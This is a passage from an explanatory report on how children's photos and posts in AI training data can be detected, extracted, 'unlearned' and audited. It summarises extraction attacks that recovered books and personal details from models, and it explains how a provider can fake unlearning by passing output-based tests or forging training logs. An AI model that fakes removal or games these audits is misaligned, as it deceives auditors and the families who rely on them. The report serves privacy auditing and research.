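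That is why 13 matched pairs were enough for 80 percent power, which means that if a developer had used a collection, the test would detect it four times out of five. The false-positive rate was 5 percent, compared with 1 percent for single documents. At 1 percent, the owner would need about 20 pairs by the same calculation. With the older published model as the reference, the researchers needed 87 pairs, but a busy children's site could easily supply that many stories. If the developer had copied only half the site, the average effect would be about half as large, and the owner would need roughly four times as many pairs.

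The owner also needs comparable stories that the developer certainly did not use, such as ones the children wrote for the site but never published. The match must be close, because training on many scientific papers raised the model's scores for unseen scientific papers more than including a particular paper raised that paper's score. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly indicated in more than 99.9 percent of trials that the model had trained on the papers. Testing more documents does not correct this error. Comparing a children's site with unpublished adult fiction might produce the same error.

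Zhang and colleagues' objection also applies to collections, because a tester still does not know how a commercial model would score the site's stories if the developer had left them out. Many companies also don't let outsiders see token probabilities, which this test requires. A positive result would still give a regulator good reason to demand the training records, especially if the developer had said it excluded children's sites.

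The result cannot identify a child. A site's owner could learn that the developer had probably copied the stories, which would be enough to support a complaint about the site. But the owner would not learn whether the developer had copied a particular girl's story, so her parents would learn little about her.

### What researchers have recovered from models

Extraction studies published in 2026 recovered both long texts and personal details. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The best run on each model recovered, almost word for word, 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers told the companies and waited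 90 days before publishing.

These results show that commercial models can hold long passages of their training data despite safeguards against reproducing it, but not that this is typical. The researchers tested eleven books still in copyright, mainly ones that earlier work had found were heavily memorized by another model, and most of their experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. The results also may not apply to a family's post, which may exist in only one place, while the web contains countless quotations from Harry Potter.

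*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personal details could be extracted from seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers collected web pages containing 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers. From GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters trained on a dataset that included these pages, they recovered 726 of the email addresses, 1,020 of the handles and 495 of the phone numbers. From Meta's smaller and newer Llama 3.2 3B, they recovered 329 email addresses, 548 handles and 388 phone numbers. Meta has not confirmed that it used those pages. The models may also have guessed some of the email addresses, since many consist of a person's name and their employer's domain.

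The researchers already had the pages, and their success depended on the original wording. When they reworded it, they recovered between a quarter and a third as many email addresses and handles. That is some comfort to people who worry about strangers, because a stranger who already has the whole page can read the address there. It is less comfort if the family has since deleted the page, or if somebody has an old copy without the contact details.

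A failed extraction shows only that the methods tried did not work. For example, GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of the book, which is evidence of its safeguards but not of how much of the rest it memorized. Even if a model could not reproduce a record at all, the developer might still have trained on it, because most training examples change the model's weights only slightly. So when parents ask whether a developer used a photograph, it does not answer them by saying that nobody has extracted it.

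### When does a model count as anonymous?

Whether personal data can be extracted from a finished model also affects whether the GDPR applies to it. According to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a model is not automatically anonymous because it contains only numbers, since information about people may be "absorbed" in the weights and someone may be able to extract it. Regulators should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. The likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions must hold "for any data subject", taking account of all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

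The attacks a developer must consider depend on their cost and time, the technology available, and the other information an attacker could have. A model that anyone can download needs more testing than one that only a company's employees can use. But the developer must also consider that unauthorized people might obtain the model, so a filter on a public chatbot does not by itself make the underlying model anonymous.

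Current audits can show that a model fails this standard more easily than they can show that it passes. The email addresses recovered from GPT-J are strong evidence that the model is not anonymous. This evidence matters even if someone who already has the whole page learns nothing new from the model, because people often have only part of a page, and the EDPB also counts data that a user obtains by accident.

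Passing is harder because the standard protects every person, while audits usually sample records and report averages. Suppose a tester picks 3,000 people at random from a training set of ten million and extracts nothing about any of them. The tester can then be 95 percent confident only that the model exposes fewer than about one person in a thousand, which could still be nearly 10,000 people. A random sample may also include few of the people most at risk, since models tend to memorize rare records first, as the French data protection authority explains.

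The EDPB lists several kinds of attack that developers should test their models against, including membership inference, and says that passing such tests is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. A model that withstood every method known in 2026 might not withstand a new one published in 2027.

A developer can get closer to the standard by training with differential privacy. In the usual version, the software limits how much any one example can change the weights at each step and adds random noise to the changes. This mathematically limits what anyone can learn about any example by any method, including ones not yet invented. The EDPB calls the use of such techniques crucial to its assessment. But they make training more expensive and the model less capable, and a limit for each photograph protects a child less if the dataset contains fifty photographs of her.

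The EDPB's standard is an insignificant likelihood, which can be above zero. A regulator may weigh the tests together with how the developer chose its sources, what it filtered out and how it trained the model. Some models can therefore meet the standard, particularly those trained on little personal data or with differential privacy. Testing alone seems unlikely to show that an ordinary image generator trained on billions of scraped photographs meets it.

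If the regulator cannot confirm a claim of anonymity from the documentation, it may find that the developer has failed its duty of accountability. The developer therefore has to support the claim, and people in the data do not have to show that their records can be recovered.

### The French auditing project

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, has turned these principles into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). It lists warning signs that a developer should check for before deciding whether to attack its own model. These include names or photographs of faces in the training data, duplicate records, rare records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and published attacks on similar models. An image generator trained on LAION-5B would show several of these signs.

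The CNIL expects most developers to need attack tests and recommends starting with the easiest. If a quick test makes the model repeat its training data, the model has memorized some of it, but finding nothing does not rule out memorization. A company that puts a non-anonymous model inside a product with protective filters may still be able to argue that the GDPR does not apply to using the product, but it must then always test the product against attacks.

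Many developers lack the tools to test their models this way. In June 2025, the CNIL started an 18-month project called PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) with the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the state's digital regulation unit PEReN, and a privacy research project led by the computer science institute Inria. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) says that research on such attacks is scattered, that much of the code is unsuitable for industrial use, and that there is no standard way to run the tests. *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the partners released a first version of the tool as open-source software on 7 December 2026.

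About thirty volunteer companies tried PANAME before its release, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The software standardises five steps of an audit, from connecting to the model to writing the report. It can run membership inference, reconstruct training data, and run attribute inference, in which a tester tries to learn a missing fact about a known person, such as an illness. The partners stress that a clean result does not rule out leaks.

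PANAME should make audits cheaper and easier to compare, but it is mainly for organisations with access to a model. The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), which sought volunteers to try the software, asked whether they could provide internal values such as token probabilities, and whether they could supply "shadow models", which are stand-ins trained for comparison. A developer can do both for its own model, but a parent can't do either for a commercial chatbot.

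The call also warned that an audit may itself process personal data, since a successful one extracts someone's data from the model. Volunteers had to work in a secure setting, limit who had access, and avoid using the results to make decisions about individuals. The last condition is sensible because a single positive result can often be wrong.

### Someone must already have the record

All of these tests require a candidate record that somebody already holds. Membership inference needs a text or picture to score. Extraction needs something to compare with the output, because models also invent plausible details. In one run of Nazare and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.2 3B produced 2,370 email addresses. Of these, 195 were correct, but nobody could have identified them without the original pages.

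The parents who posted a birthday photograph have it and could give it to a tester. The family of the girl at the swimming carnival may never have seen the school's picture of her, and they could not use a different picture of her instead, because a test for one photograph does not detect another.

The developer is in a better position, because its training set is a complete list of candidates. It can audit its model for memorization by drawing records at random and testing whether the model reproduces them, without identifying the people in them. A regulator with access to the training set could run the same audit, but it would have to find the swimmer's picture before it could answer her parents.

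## Can a trained model be made to forget people, and can anyone check that it did?

Even if a regulator found the swimmer's picture in a developer's training set and the developer agreed to delete it, the model would not change, because the picture has already contributed to the weights. Authorities have sometimes made companies destroy whole models for this reason. Machine unlearning is a cheaper remedy, in which the developer changes the trained model so that it behaves as if chosen records had never been in its training set. Researchers call those records the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set.

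### What counts as forgetting?

The obvious comparison for an unlearned model is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Software picks the initial weights and the order of the examples at random, so retraining twice would produce two slightly different models. A definition of unlearning therefore has to compare how likely each possible model is under unlearning and under retraining. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models trained without the forget set.

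Approximate unlearning allows some difference. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use the standard definition, which has two parameters, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). Let U be the model that unlearning produces and R a model trained only on the retain set. For every set S of possible models, the definition requires that

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

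and that the same holds with U and R exchanged. In words, no kind of model may be much more likely after unlearning than after retraining, or much less likely. The factor e^ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance.

For example, let S contain the models that complete the caption of the Perth mural photograph with both boys' names. Suppose a model trained without the caption would do this one time in a million, by luck. If ε is 0.1 and δ is one in a million, unlearning can produce such a model at most about 2.1 times in a million. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact. If ε is 50, e^ε is about 5 × 10^21, so the limit on this probability is far above 1 and the guarantee rules out nothing.

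### Retraining all or part of the model

Retraining a model from scratch without a person's records removes their influence exactly, because records left out of training cannot affect the weights. It is also the most expensive option. The developer has to discard the first model and everything it spent on training it, and another request may arrive the next day. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer could collect requests and retrain periodically, but it might still have to retrain many times.

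Sharded training reduces the retraining needed to remove a record. In the best-known scheme, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), the developer divides its data into separate parts, or shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' outputs. Each record affects only one model, so the developer can delete the record and retrain only that model. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, classes this as exact unlearning.

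With 20 shards of equal size, deleting one record means retraining a twentieth of the system. If 100 people ask for deletion and each has one record placed at random in the data, the chance that a given shard contains none of those records is (19/20)^100, or about 0.6 percent. On average, the developer has to retrain more than 99 percent of the system. For K shards and m randomly placed records, the expected share to retrain is 1 − (1 − 1/K)^m.

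| Scattered records to remove | Retrained with 20 shards | Retrained with 1,000 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% |
| 399 (the links Human Rights Watch sent LAION) | Practically 100% | 33% |

If a developer split LAION-5B into 1,000 shards, each model would train on fewer than six million pictures, and the developer would have to run all 1,000 models to produce one image. Sorting the data can reduce the number of shards that deletion requests affect. If the developer put every school website in one shard, 399 requests about school photographs would mean retraining only that shard's model, but the developer would have to foresee such requests before training. Bogen and colleagues note that developers cannot apply these schemes afterwards to a model trained in the ordinary way, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) addresses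 exact deletion from language models with billions of parameters.

### Editing the weights

Most methods avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model. In ordinary training, software measures the model's error on some examples, called the loss, and moves the weights in the direction that reduces it. Gradient ascent moves them the other way for the forget set:

new weights = old weights + η × (gradient of the loss on the forget set)

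The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. After enough steps, the model predicts the forgotten records badly. The model uses the same weights for everything else it does, so developers often alternate these steps with ordinary training on the retain set.

Predicting a record badly is also different from never having seen it. A model trained without the birthday party caption would still predict it fairly well, because thousands of other captions mention children's birthday parties. Unusually poor predictions for this caption would reveal that somebody had asked for its removal.

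Other methods estimate how much the forgotten records changed the weights and subtract that effect, or continue training on the retain set in the hope that the old records' influence fades. A smaller group adds controlled random noise, or returns to a copy of the model saved earlier in training and continues from there without the forget set. Methods in this group have mathematical proofs that they achieve a particular ε and δ under stated assumptions.

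Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested unlearning methods with and without proofs. They repeatedly trained a model on randomly selected batches from a candidate set, used the unlearning method to remove those batches, and had an auditor guess from the result which batches they had chosen. If unlearning worked, the auditor could do little better than chance. From the number of correct guesses, they calculated a value that the true ε exceeds with high confidence. On an image classifier and a model of Shakespeare's text, the methods without proofs often had an ε above 50 or 60, which amounts to no guarantee. For the methods with proofs, the audit found nothing that contradicted the claimed values.

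The auditor in this test was unusually strong. It knew the initial weights and the order of the training data, and it could run the whole process as often as it liked. Outsiders would find it harder to exploit what the weaker methods leave behind. But the models were small, and the proofs do not easily carry over to large ones. Xue and colleagues write that the provable methods need a lot of computation and often rest on assumptions that large networks do not satisfy.

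The records that most need removal may also be the hardest to remove. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) tested unlearning methods on image classifiers, using sets of 3,000 pictures to be forgotten, and found that most methods did worse when the model had memorized the pictures more strongly. Strongly memorized pictures are also the ones a tester is most likely to detect or extract.

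### Does the material come back?

Developers usually fine-tune a model after releasing it, meaning they train it further on new tasks. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model. Several studies have found that fine-tuning can undo unlearning even if the new data contains none of the forgotten material.

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) summarises evidence that unlearning can be reversed. In language models, fine-tuning on data that doesn't contain the forgotten answers brings them back. In image models, further training on the retain set alone restores accuracy on the forget set for most unlearning methods, but not for a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. This difference suggests that the edited models had kept information that the retrained model never had.

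Researchers disagree about which data has this effect. Results from an earlier benchmark pointed mainly to data on the same topic, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that sentence form mattered more. Training on texts in the same format about other people restored the forgotten answers, while training on texts about the same people in a different format did not. If the same holds for captions, a company that removed the Perth caption might bring the boys' names back by fine-tuning on ordinary captions that give other children's names, ages and preschools. The proposed defence is to paraphrase the forget set during unlearning.

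*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which unlearning makes a model less likely to express some knowledge but leaves the underlying structure intact, so later training can expose the knowledge again. The account covers only knowledge acquired during fine-tuning, not during the much longer pre-training stage, in which models take in most scraped text. A forum post, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, argues more informally that what people see as one ability is spread across the weights and mixed with everything else, so there is no reason to expect removing it to be easy.

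Even retraining sometimes fails to keep material out. *When Forgotten Facts Return* studies models of knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts linking people, places and things. There, the retrained model also recovered forgotten facts after fine-tuning on data that contained none of them, most likely because the remaining facts imply some of the deleted ones. For example, a model that has a child's school and her brother's home town can make a good guess at her home town.

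### Removing data and suppressing outputs

"Unlearning" can refer to two different aims, and achieving one does not guarantee the other. A developer may want to remove the effect of certain training data from the weights, or to suppress certain outputs through further training or a filter that blocks them before users see them. Bogen and colleagues argue that people often confuse these aims.

A developer that suppresses the caption of the Perth photograph may get its chatbot to refuse to complete the caption, but the information may still be in the weights, and fine-tuning or an unusual prompt could bring it out. A company that licenses the model without the filter would get the information too. Suppression probably does not satisfy a law that requires removal of the record itself. Bogen and colleagues caution that lawyers still debate how the GDPR's right to erasure (Article 17) applies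 to trained models.

Conversely, a model can still produce information after a developer removes the record of it. A model that never saw a phone number can produce it by chance or by following the pattern of other numbers. Bogen and colleagues also cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw him because he appears in some of the personal photographs it was trained on. In a more troubling example, a developer removes all of one patient's records and retrains the model, but keeps the records of similar patients. When a user enters the patient's age and address, the model correctly infers her illness, so she loses her privacy even though her records were deleted.

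Suppression has a drawback for people the developer cannot identify, because a filter has to recognise what it blocks. A system without any trace of Spider-Man could not reliably keep him out of its pictures. Likewise, a filter that stopped an image generator from drawing the girl at the swimming carnival would need a record of her face. Her parents would have to supply one, and the developer would keep it for as long as it offered the product.

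The paper by Bogen, Cooper and their co-authors appeared in the NeurIPS 2025 position paper track as Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025). Later work has largely adopted the distinction between removal and suppression. *SoK* (2025), an overview of unlearning for large language models, treats them as separate goals and calls suppression the more pragmatic one, since full removal often means changing all the weights and nobody can easily guarantee that it is irreversible. The fine-tuning experiments provide a practical test. If harmless training brings the material back, but would not produce it in a model retrained without it, the developer had probably only suppressed it.

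Suppression can still be useful. A parent who fears that strangers will get her son's name from a chatbot may care little whether some trace of it remains in the weights. But if she refused consent to the training itself, a filter doesn't address her objection.

### Every method needs a list

All the methods described so far require the developer to identify the records to remove. The developer must know which records to leave out when retraining, or which shards contain them when using SISA. Gradient ascent calculates its steps from the records themselves.

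Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) seem to offer an exception in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*. They worry that companies keep people's records for months after a deletion request, because most unlearning methods need the records and companies process requests in batches. Their method, RELOAD, lets a company delete the records immediately. The gradient for the whole training set is the sum of the gradients for the deleted records and the retained records. A company that saved the total at the end of training can therefore calculate the gradient for the retained records and subtract it to get the gradient for the deleted ones. RELOAD then takes one gradient ascent step, resets the weights most closely tied to the deleted records, and fine-tunes the model on retained data. On a seven-billion-parameter language model, this removed information about fictional authors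 in under eight minutes.

But the company still has to know which records to keep, and a complete list of those also determines which ones to delete. Newatia and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "we cannot unlearn from nothing."

Developers can unlearn a person's record without knowing her name if they have its row number or the file itself. The girl in the uncaptioned swimming photograph could be included if her school sent a perceptual hash of the picture and the developer found a match. Unlearning cannot help people whose records nobody can locate, because the family does not know that the picture exists, the school has closed, or no software recognises the swimmer as a child.

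The definition of unlearning measures success against a model trained on the whole retain set, which includes everyone missing from the forget set. If a developer listed 80 percent of the children in its data for removal and carried out exact unlearning, the result would be perfect by the technical standard, yet as likely to hold traces of the other 20 percent as a model retrained without the listed children.

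A model can also forget some facts about a person and keep others. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, trained a language model on facts about invented authors and then used gradient ascent to remove some facts about 20 of them. The average probability the model gave to the targeted answers fell from 0.995 to 0.312. For other facts about the same authors, it fell from 0.996 to 0.624, which was hardly more than the general damage, since facts about unrelated authors fell to 0.658. Removing a boy's school from a model would therefore probably not remove his age.

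Listing more facts than necessary in a forget request does not solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues added facts that the model had never learned, its score on questions about unrelated authors fell to 0.412, so the extra requests mostly damaged the model. Families risk listing too much or too little because they cannot see which details a model has retained. Kim and colleagues propose prompting the model many times about a person and using whatever it consistently reproduces as the forget set. This works without the training data and catches details the family would have missed, but it still requires the person's name.

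An incomplete copy of a text may be enough for an unlearning request. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) tested unlearning with incomplete texts and found that results worsened noticeably only when more than a certain amount was missing. A mother who has saved most of a deleted blog post could therefore still make a useful request. Copies she does not know about are a bigger problem. If two parents photograph the same birthday cake and only one asks for deletion, the other photograph stays in the retain set and teaches the model nearly the same thing. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) argues that existing methods conflict with the original aim of unlearning when the data contains similar records like these.

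### Could developers remove concepts or sources instead?

Developers might not need to list people one by one. They could remove everything the model learned from a preschool's website, or everything it learned about real children.

Removing a source works well when the dataset records where each row came from. The developer can add every row from the preschool's domain to the forget set, which covers children whom nobody has identified. A forget set like this is much easier to compile, but it misses the same things as excluding a source before training, such as pictures copied to another site.

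Concepts are much harder to remove, as Bogen and colleagues illustrate with Spider-Man. A developer could delete all the copyrighted pictures of him that it finds, but it would have to decide whether to delete photographs of children in Spider-Man costumes. If it removed every spider, comic book and red-and-blue outfit, it would lose a lot of harmless material. The data from which a model learns what Spider-Man looks like has no natural boundary, and the same is true for the concept of childhood.

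Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when a developer finds only some of the data behind an unwanted pattern. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, they corrupted 1 percent of the training pictures for image classifiers, for example by adding a small white patch to some pictures and giving them the wrong label. Even when they identified 80 percent of the corrupted pictures and retrained without them, the remaining fifth was enough to cause the damage. One method that takes less computation than retraining removed the effect of the white patch when they identified only 10 percent of the corrupted pictures, but it failed completely when they instead swapped the labels of similar classes.

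These results concern patterns that a model learns from many records, so a partial list of those records can sometimes be enough to make it forget a concept. A partial list is never enough to make it forget details specific to an unlisted person, such as a caption that appears once. Making a model forget that white patches signal a certain label is also different from making it forget one picture.

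Suppressing a whole concept may still protect more people than removing their records would. If an image generator could not draw realistic children, nobody could use it to make abusive pictures of the girl at the carnival, whether or not her photograph was on a list. If the suppression survived fine-tuning, it would remove one of the worst dangers to children in scraped data, though it would also block some innocent uses. The developer would still have used the girl's picture without permission, and the picture might still have left traces in the weights.

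### Who can check, and with what access?

A family that gets an email confirming that its data was removed has no obvious way to check. Xue and colleagues describe a data owner who asks for removal, a model provider that carries it out, and an auditor who judges the result. The data owner can also be the auditor, as when a family tests a chatbot itself, or a regulator may appoint an independent one. Their survey divides the checks into those that examine the model's behaviour and those that examine its weights or training.

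| Check | Who could run it | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for a marker that the owner hid in the data before training | The data owner | Usually only questions to the model | The marker may disappear while the real records remain |
| Membership inference, or trying to reconstruct the deleted record | An owner or auditor who has the record | Questions to the model for some methods, its weights for others | Accuracy varies from model to model |
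| Measuring how well the model does on the deleted records | An auditor who has the records | Mostly questions to the model | A provider can fake poor performance |
| Checking the mathematical guarantee of an unlearning method | An auditor inside the company | The weights and details of the training | High cost, and it fits only certain methods |
| Repeating the retraining from logs | An auditor inside the company | The logs, the data and saved copies of the model | High cost, and a provider can forge logs |
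| Verifying a cryptographic proof of retraining | Anyone with the proof | The proof and the provider's published commitments | Very high cost for the provider |

None of these checks is both easy and conclusive. Xue and colleagues rate every behavioural check as lacking both a formal guarantee and stable accuracy, while the methods that offer guarantees need inside access and scale poorly. The checks can also contradict each other, so a company that chooses its own test can choose one its model passes, even though the model may fail another.

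Membership inference is especially weak evidence of deletion, because tests of single documents miss most of what a model was trained on. If a developer ignored a deletion request, the parents would probably receive the same reassuring result as if it had complied. An auditor who can compare the model before and after the request has better evidence, but few companies would share both versions.

Markers can disappear while the model still retains the data they were meant to track, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *SMS*. Usually the owner mixes altered examples into the data and later checks whether the model still responds to them. After approximate unlearning, that response fades much faster than the model's accuracy on the genuine examples, so losing it doesn't show that the model has forgotten them. The paper's alternative hides a small signal, called a seed, in every genuine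 record and trains the model to retain the seeds while learning its main task. It worked better than ordinary markers in tests on three datasets. As with canaries, the owner has to add the seeds before the developer collects the data, and the developer also has to agree to train the model this way. The scheme could therefore suit a hospital that shares scans with an AI company, but not scraped data.

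### Why the weights cannot settle it

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even full access to a model's weights is not enough for an auditor to verify that the model has forgotten someone's data, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

At each training step, the software calculates a gradient for every example in a small batch, averages them, and moves the weights by that average. Many different batches can have almost the same average. If one step used the Perth mural photograph, the developer may be able to find a batch without it whose average is nearly identical. If the developer can do this for every step that used the photograph, there is a sequence of training steps that never uses it and still ends at almost the same weights. An auditor has to tolerate such small differences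 anyway, since the same calculation can give slightly different results on different computers. Thudi and colleagues carried out such substitutions for standard models and datasets.

A trained model has been compared to a castle built from Lego bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend asks for her brick back, you could take the castle apart to return it, or leave the castle as it is and hand her an identical brick that another friend lent you. She can't tell whose brick is in the wall by looking at the castle.

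Thudi and colleagues reject the argument that a model has in effect forgotten a photograph if its weights could have arisen without it, because a developer could then claim to have unlearned a record without doing anything. The definition with ε and δ gives another reason to reject it. It compares how likely each procedure is to produce various models, and honest random training without the photograph might hardly ever choose the sequence of batches that produces those weights. These probabilities cannot be determined from a single set of weights.

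Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can only check the procedure. The developer has to use an unlearning method that would remove the record if carried out properly, and provide evidence that it followed that method. Training logs are poor evidence by themselves, because a developer who can find substitute batches can also write them into the log.

### Looking inside the model

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed that a dishonest provider can pass common tests of a model's outputs without removing the information from the model. They propose that auditors instead examine the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers its layers compute while turning an input into an answer.

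The auditor runs the original model and the supposedly unlearned one on the forgotten pictures and on comparable pictures that the developer was allowed to keep. For each picture, the software checks whether different units in the network become active, how far the representation has moved, whether the pictures nearest to it have changed, and whether it still fits well among similar pictures. At least two of these measures must have changed more for the forgotten pictures than for the others, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. The comparison guards against mistaking ordinary updates, which affect all pictures, for removal.

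Across three image datasets and several unlearning methods, the check recognised 98.9 percent of removals of a whole class, such as all the pictures of one person, and 94.9 percent of removals of individual pictures. It also rejected more than 99 percent of faked removals. The best output-based test scored more than five percentage points lower on genuine removals and caught hardly any of the fakes.

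These results come from image classifiers much smaller than a commercial image generator, and the method has not yet been extended to generative models. The auditor needs the forget set, a sample of the retained data, and both versions of the model, running in an environment that reports their internal numbers truthfully. In the main tests on individual pictures, the requests covered 10 percent of the training data, whereas a family would ask for one picture among billions to be forgotten. Because the check compares group averages, it would probably have little power for a single photograph.

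Partial compliance is harder to catch than a completely faked removal. When the researchers removed only three quarters of the individual pictures in a request, the check still accepted the result 65 percent of the time. If that result carried over to real cases, a developer that removed 300 of 399 children's photographs would have had a fair chance of passing.

### Proving a retraining

Cryptography could supply the evidence about the procedure that Thudi and colleagues ask for. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *zkUnlearner*. The developer first commits to its training data, as in the proofs of training described earlier. When someone asks for removal, the developer retrains the model without her records and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it trained the new model on the committed data minus those records.

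Their system gives each piece of data an on/off bit. If the bit for a photograph is off, the calculation replaces the photograph with blanks at every training step, and the proof covers the bits along with everything else. A bit can also control part of a record, so a developer could blank the pixels of one child's face in a class picture and keep the rest. Outsiders cannot tell from the proof which records the developer removed, or how many.

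The system also makes forgery harder because a publicly verifiable random procedure chooses the batches, so the developer cannot search for convenient substitutes. Near-copies in the retain set remain a problem because they have almost the same effect on the weights as the deleted record, whichever batches the procedure picks. The developer can be required to prove how similar the remaining records are to the deleted one, which would flag the second parent's photograph of the birthday cake. Somebody would still have to decide whether to delete that photograph without asking the parent.

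These guarantees require a lot of computation because the system proves a full retraining. The developer must retrain the model and then produce the proof, which is as slow as producing other proofs of training. Trusted hardware requires less computation, and researchers have used it to certify deletions under SISA.

Scraped data adds a problem that faster proofs would not solve. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' setting, each data owner contributes a dataset and tells the developer which of its entries to remove. The family of the girl at the swimming carnival contributed nothing and has no entry number to give. Somebody would have to find her picture in the committed data before the developer could remove it. Even then, the proof would cover only the new model. The developer could keep running the old one, and if it had published the old weights, as Stable Diffusion's developers did, anyone who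 had downloaded them would still have them.

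## What can stand in for the consent of people who cannot be asked?

A developer that cannot find the girl at the swimming carnival cannot ask permission to use her picture or remove it from a model. Medical researchers, librarians and Indigenous peoples dealt with missing permission long before AI developers did, and they found different substitutes for it. Computer scientists have since added a method that protects people without identifying them.

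### Letting a committee decide

Federally funded researchers in the United States normally need informed consent from the people they study. Under the regulations known as the Common Rule, an institutional review board can waive this requirement. The board must have at least five members, including at least one from outside the sciences and at least one with no other connection to the institution. Members may not help review a project in which they have a conflicting interest.

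The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the regulations. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board that waives consent must find and document five things:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations.
- Researchers could not practicably carry out the research without the waiver.
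- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the research without it in that form.
- The waiver will not adversely affect the rights and welfare of the people concerned.
- Whenever appropriate, researchers will give those people further information afterwards.

A university with a federal grant that wanted to train an image generator on LAION-5B would have little trouble meeting the practicability condition for waiving consent. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia tells its researchers that the test is whether the study itself would be impracticable without the waiver, not whether getting consent would be. Training on billions of pictures would be impracticable if the university had to write to every family first. The condition about identifiable information is stricter. A review board could ask why the university needs real faces, and blurred ones seem to work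 about as well for a model that only matches pictures with text.

The decision would depend mostly on risk. In July 2022, a committee that advises HHS but does not set its policy thought that AI research on existing data would probably count as minimal risk, because collecting and using data "has become a ubiquitous reality of everyday life". That reasoning is circular, because the more companies scrape, the more ordinary scraping becomes and the less risk a board sees in the next scrape. Boards are also supposed to ignore the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers, so the committee expected most of them to leave out harms to groups. A board might then approve the generator without considering the explicit fakes that people could make with it.

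The regulations limit a board's power to waive consent. If someone has refused broad consent, which is a general permission to store her data and use it in later research, no board can waive her consent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a board may waive parental permission where requiring it is not a reasonable way to protect the children in a study, as with neglected or abused children, but only if another suitable mechanism protects them instead. This rule would suit scraped photographs well, because someone still has to protect a child whose parents cannot be asked.

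Most research on scraped data never needs a waiver of consent. The Common Rule exempts research that reuses identifiable information if it is publicly available, including information about children. It also treats information as identifiable only if the researcher can readily work out whose it is. An American board would therefore ask whether the researchers could recognise the swimmer, not whether her classmates could, as the EDPB would. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) reports that boards generally rule studies of public data exempt, or not human subjects research. Hong and colleagues found passports and résumés in CommonPool during an audit that their own board had ruled was not human subjects research. The HHS committee concluded that much AI research complies with the rule without necessarily protecting people adequately, and that studies which did fall under the rule would very likely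 qualify for a waiver.

Companies are even less likely to face this kind of review, because the Common Rule binds only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. *AI and the "downstream" risks of research*, from PRIM&R, an American association for research ethics professionals, gives this as one reason why much AI research escapes oversight. A company that scrapes the web with its own money needs no board approval, and in the EU, a company relying on legitimate interest does the balancing itself. Lawmakers could require a board to review large scrapes. The Common Rule's outside member, ban on conflicts of interest and written reasons would be worth copying, but copying its exemption for public data would defeat the purpose.

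Institutions must keep a board's minutes and written findings for at least three years. Federal inspectors may read and copy these records to check the board's work, but the rule does not give the girl's parents the same right.

### Licences for owners nobody can find

Copyright law has a procedure for orphan works, whose copyright owners nobody has managed to identify or locate. The European Union's *Directive 2012/28/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) allows libraries, schools, museums, archives and public broadcasters to digitise such works from their collections and put them online. The institution must first search diligently for each work's owner, in sources that each country lists, and record the search. The result goes into a public database at the EU's intellectual property office. An owner who turns up can end the orphan status at any time and claim fair compensation.

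The search replaces the owner's permission. The institution itself decides that it has searched enough, but anyone can look up the outcome.

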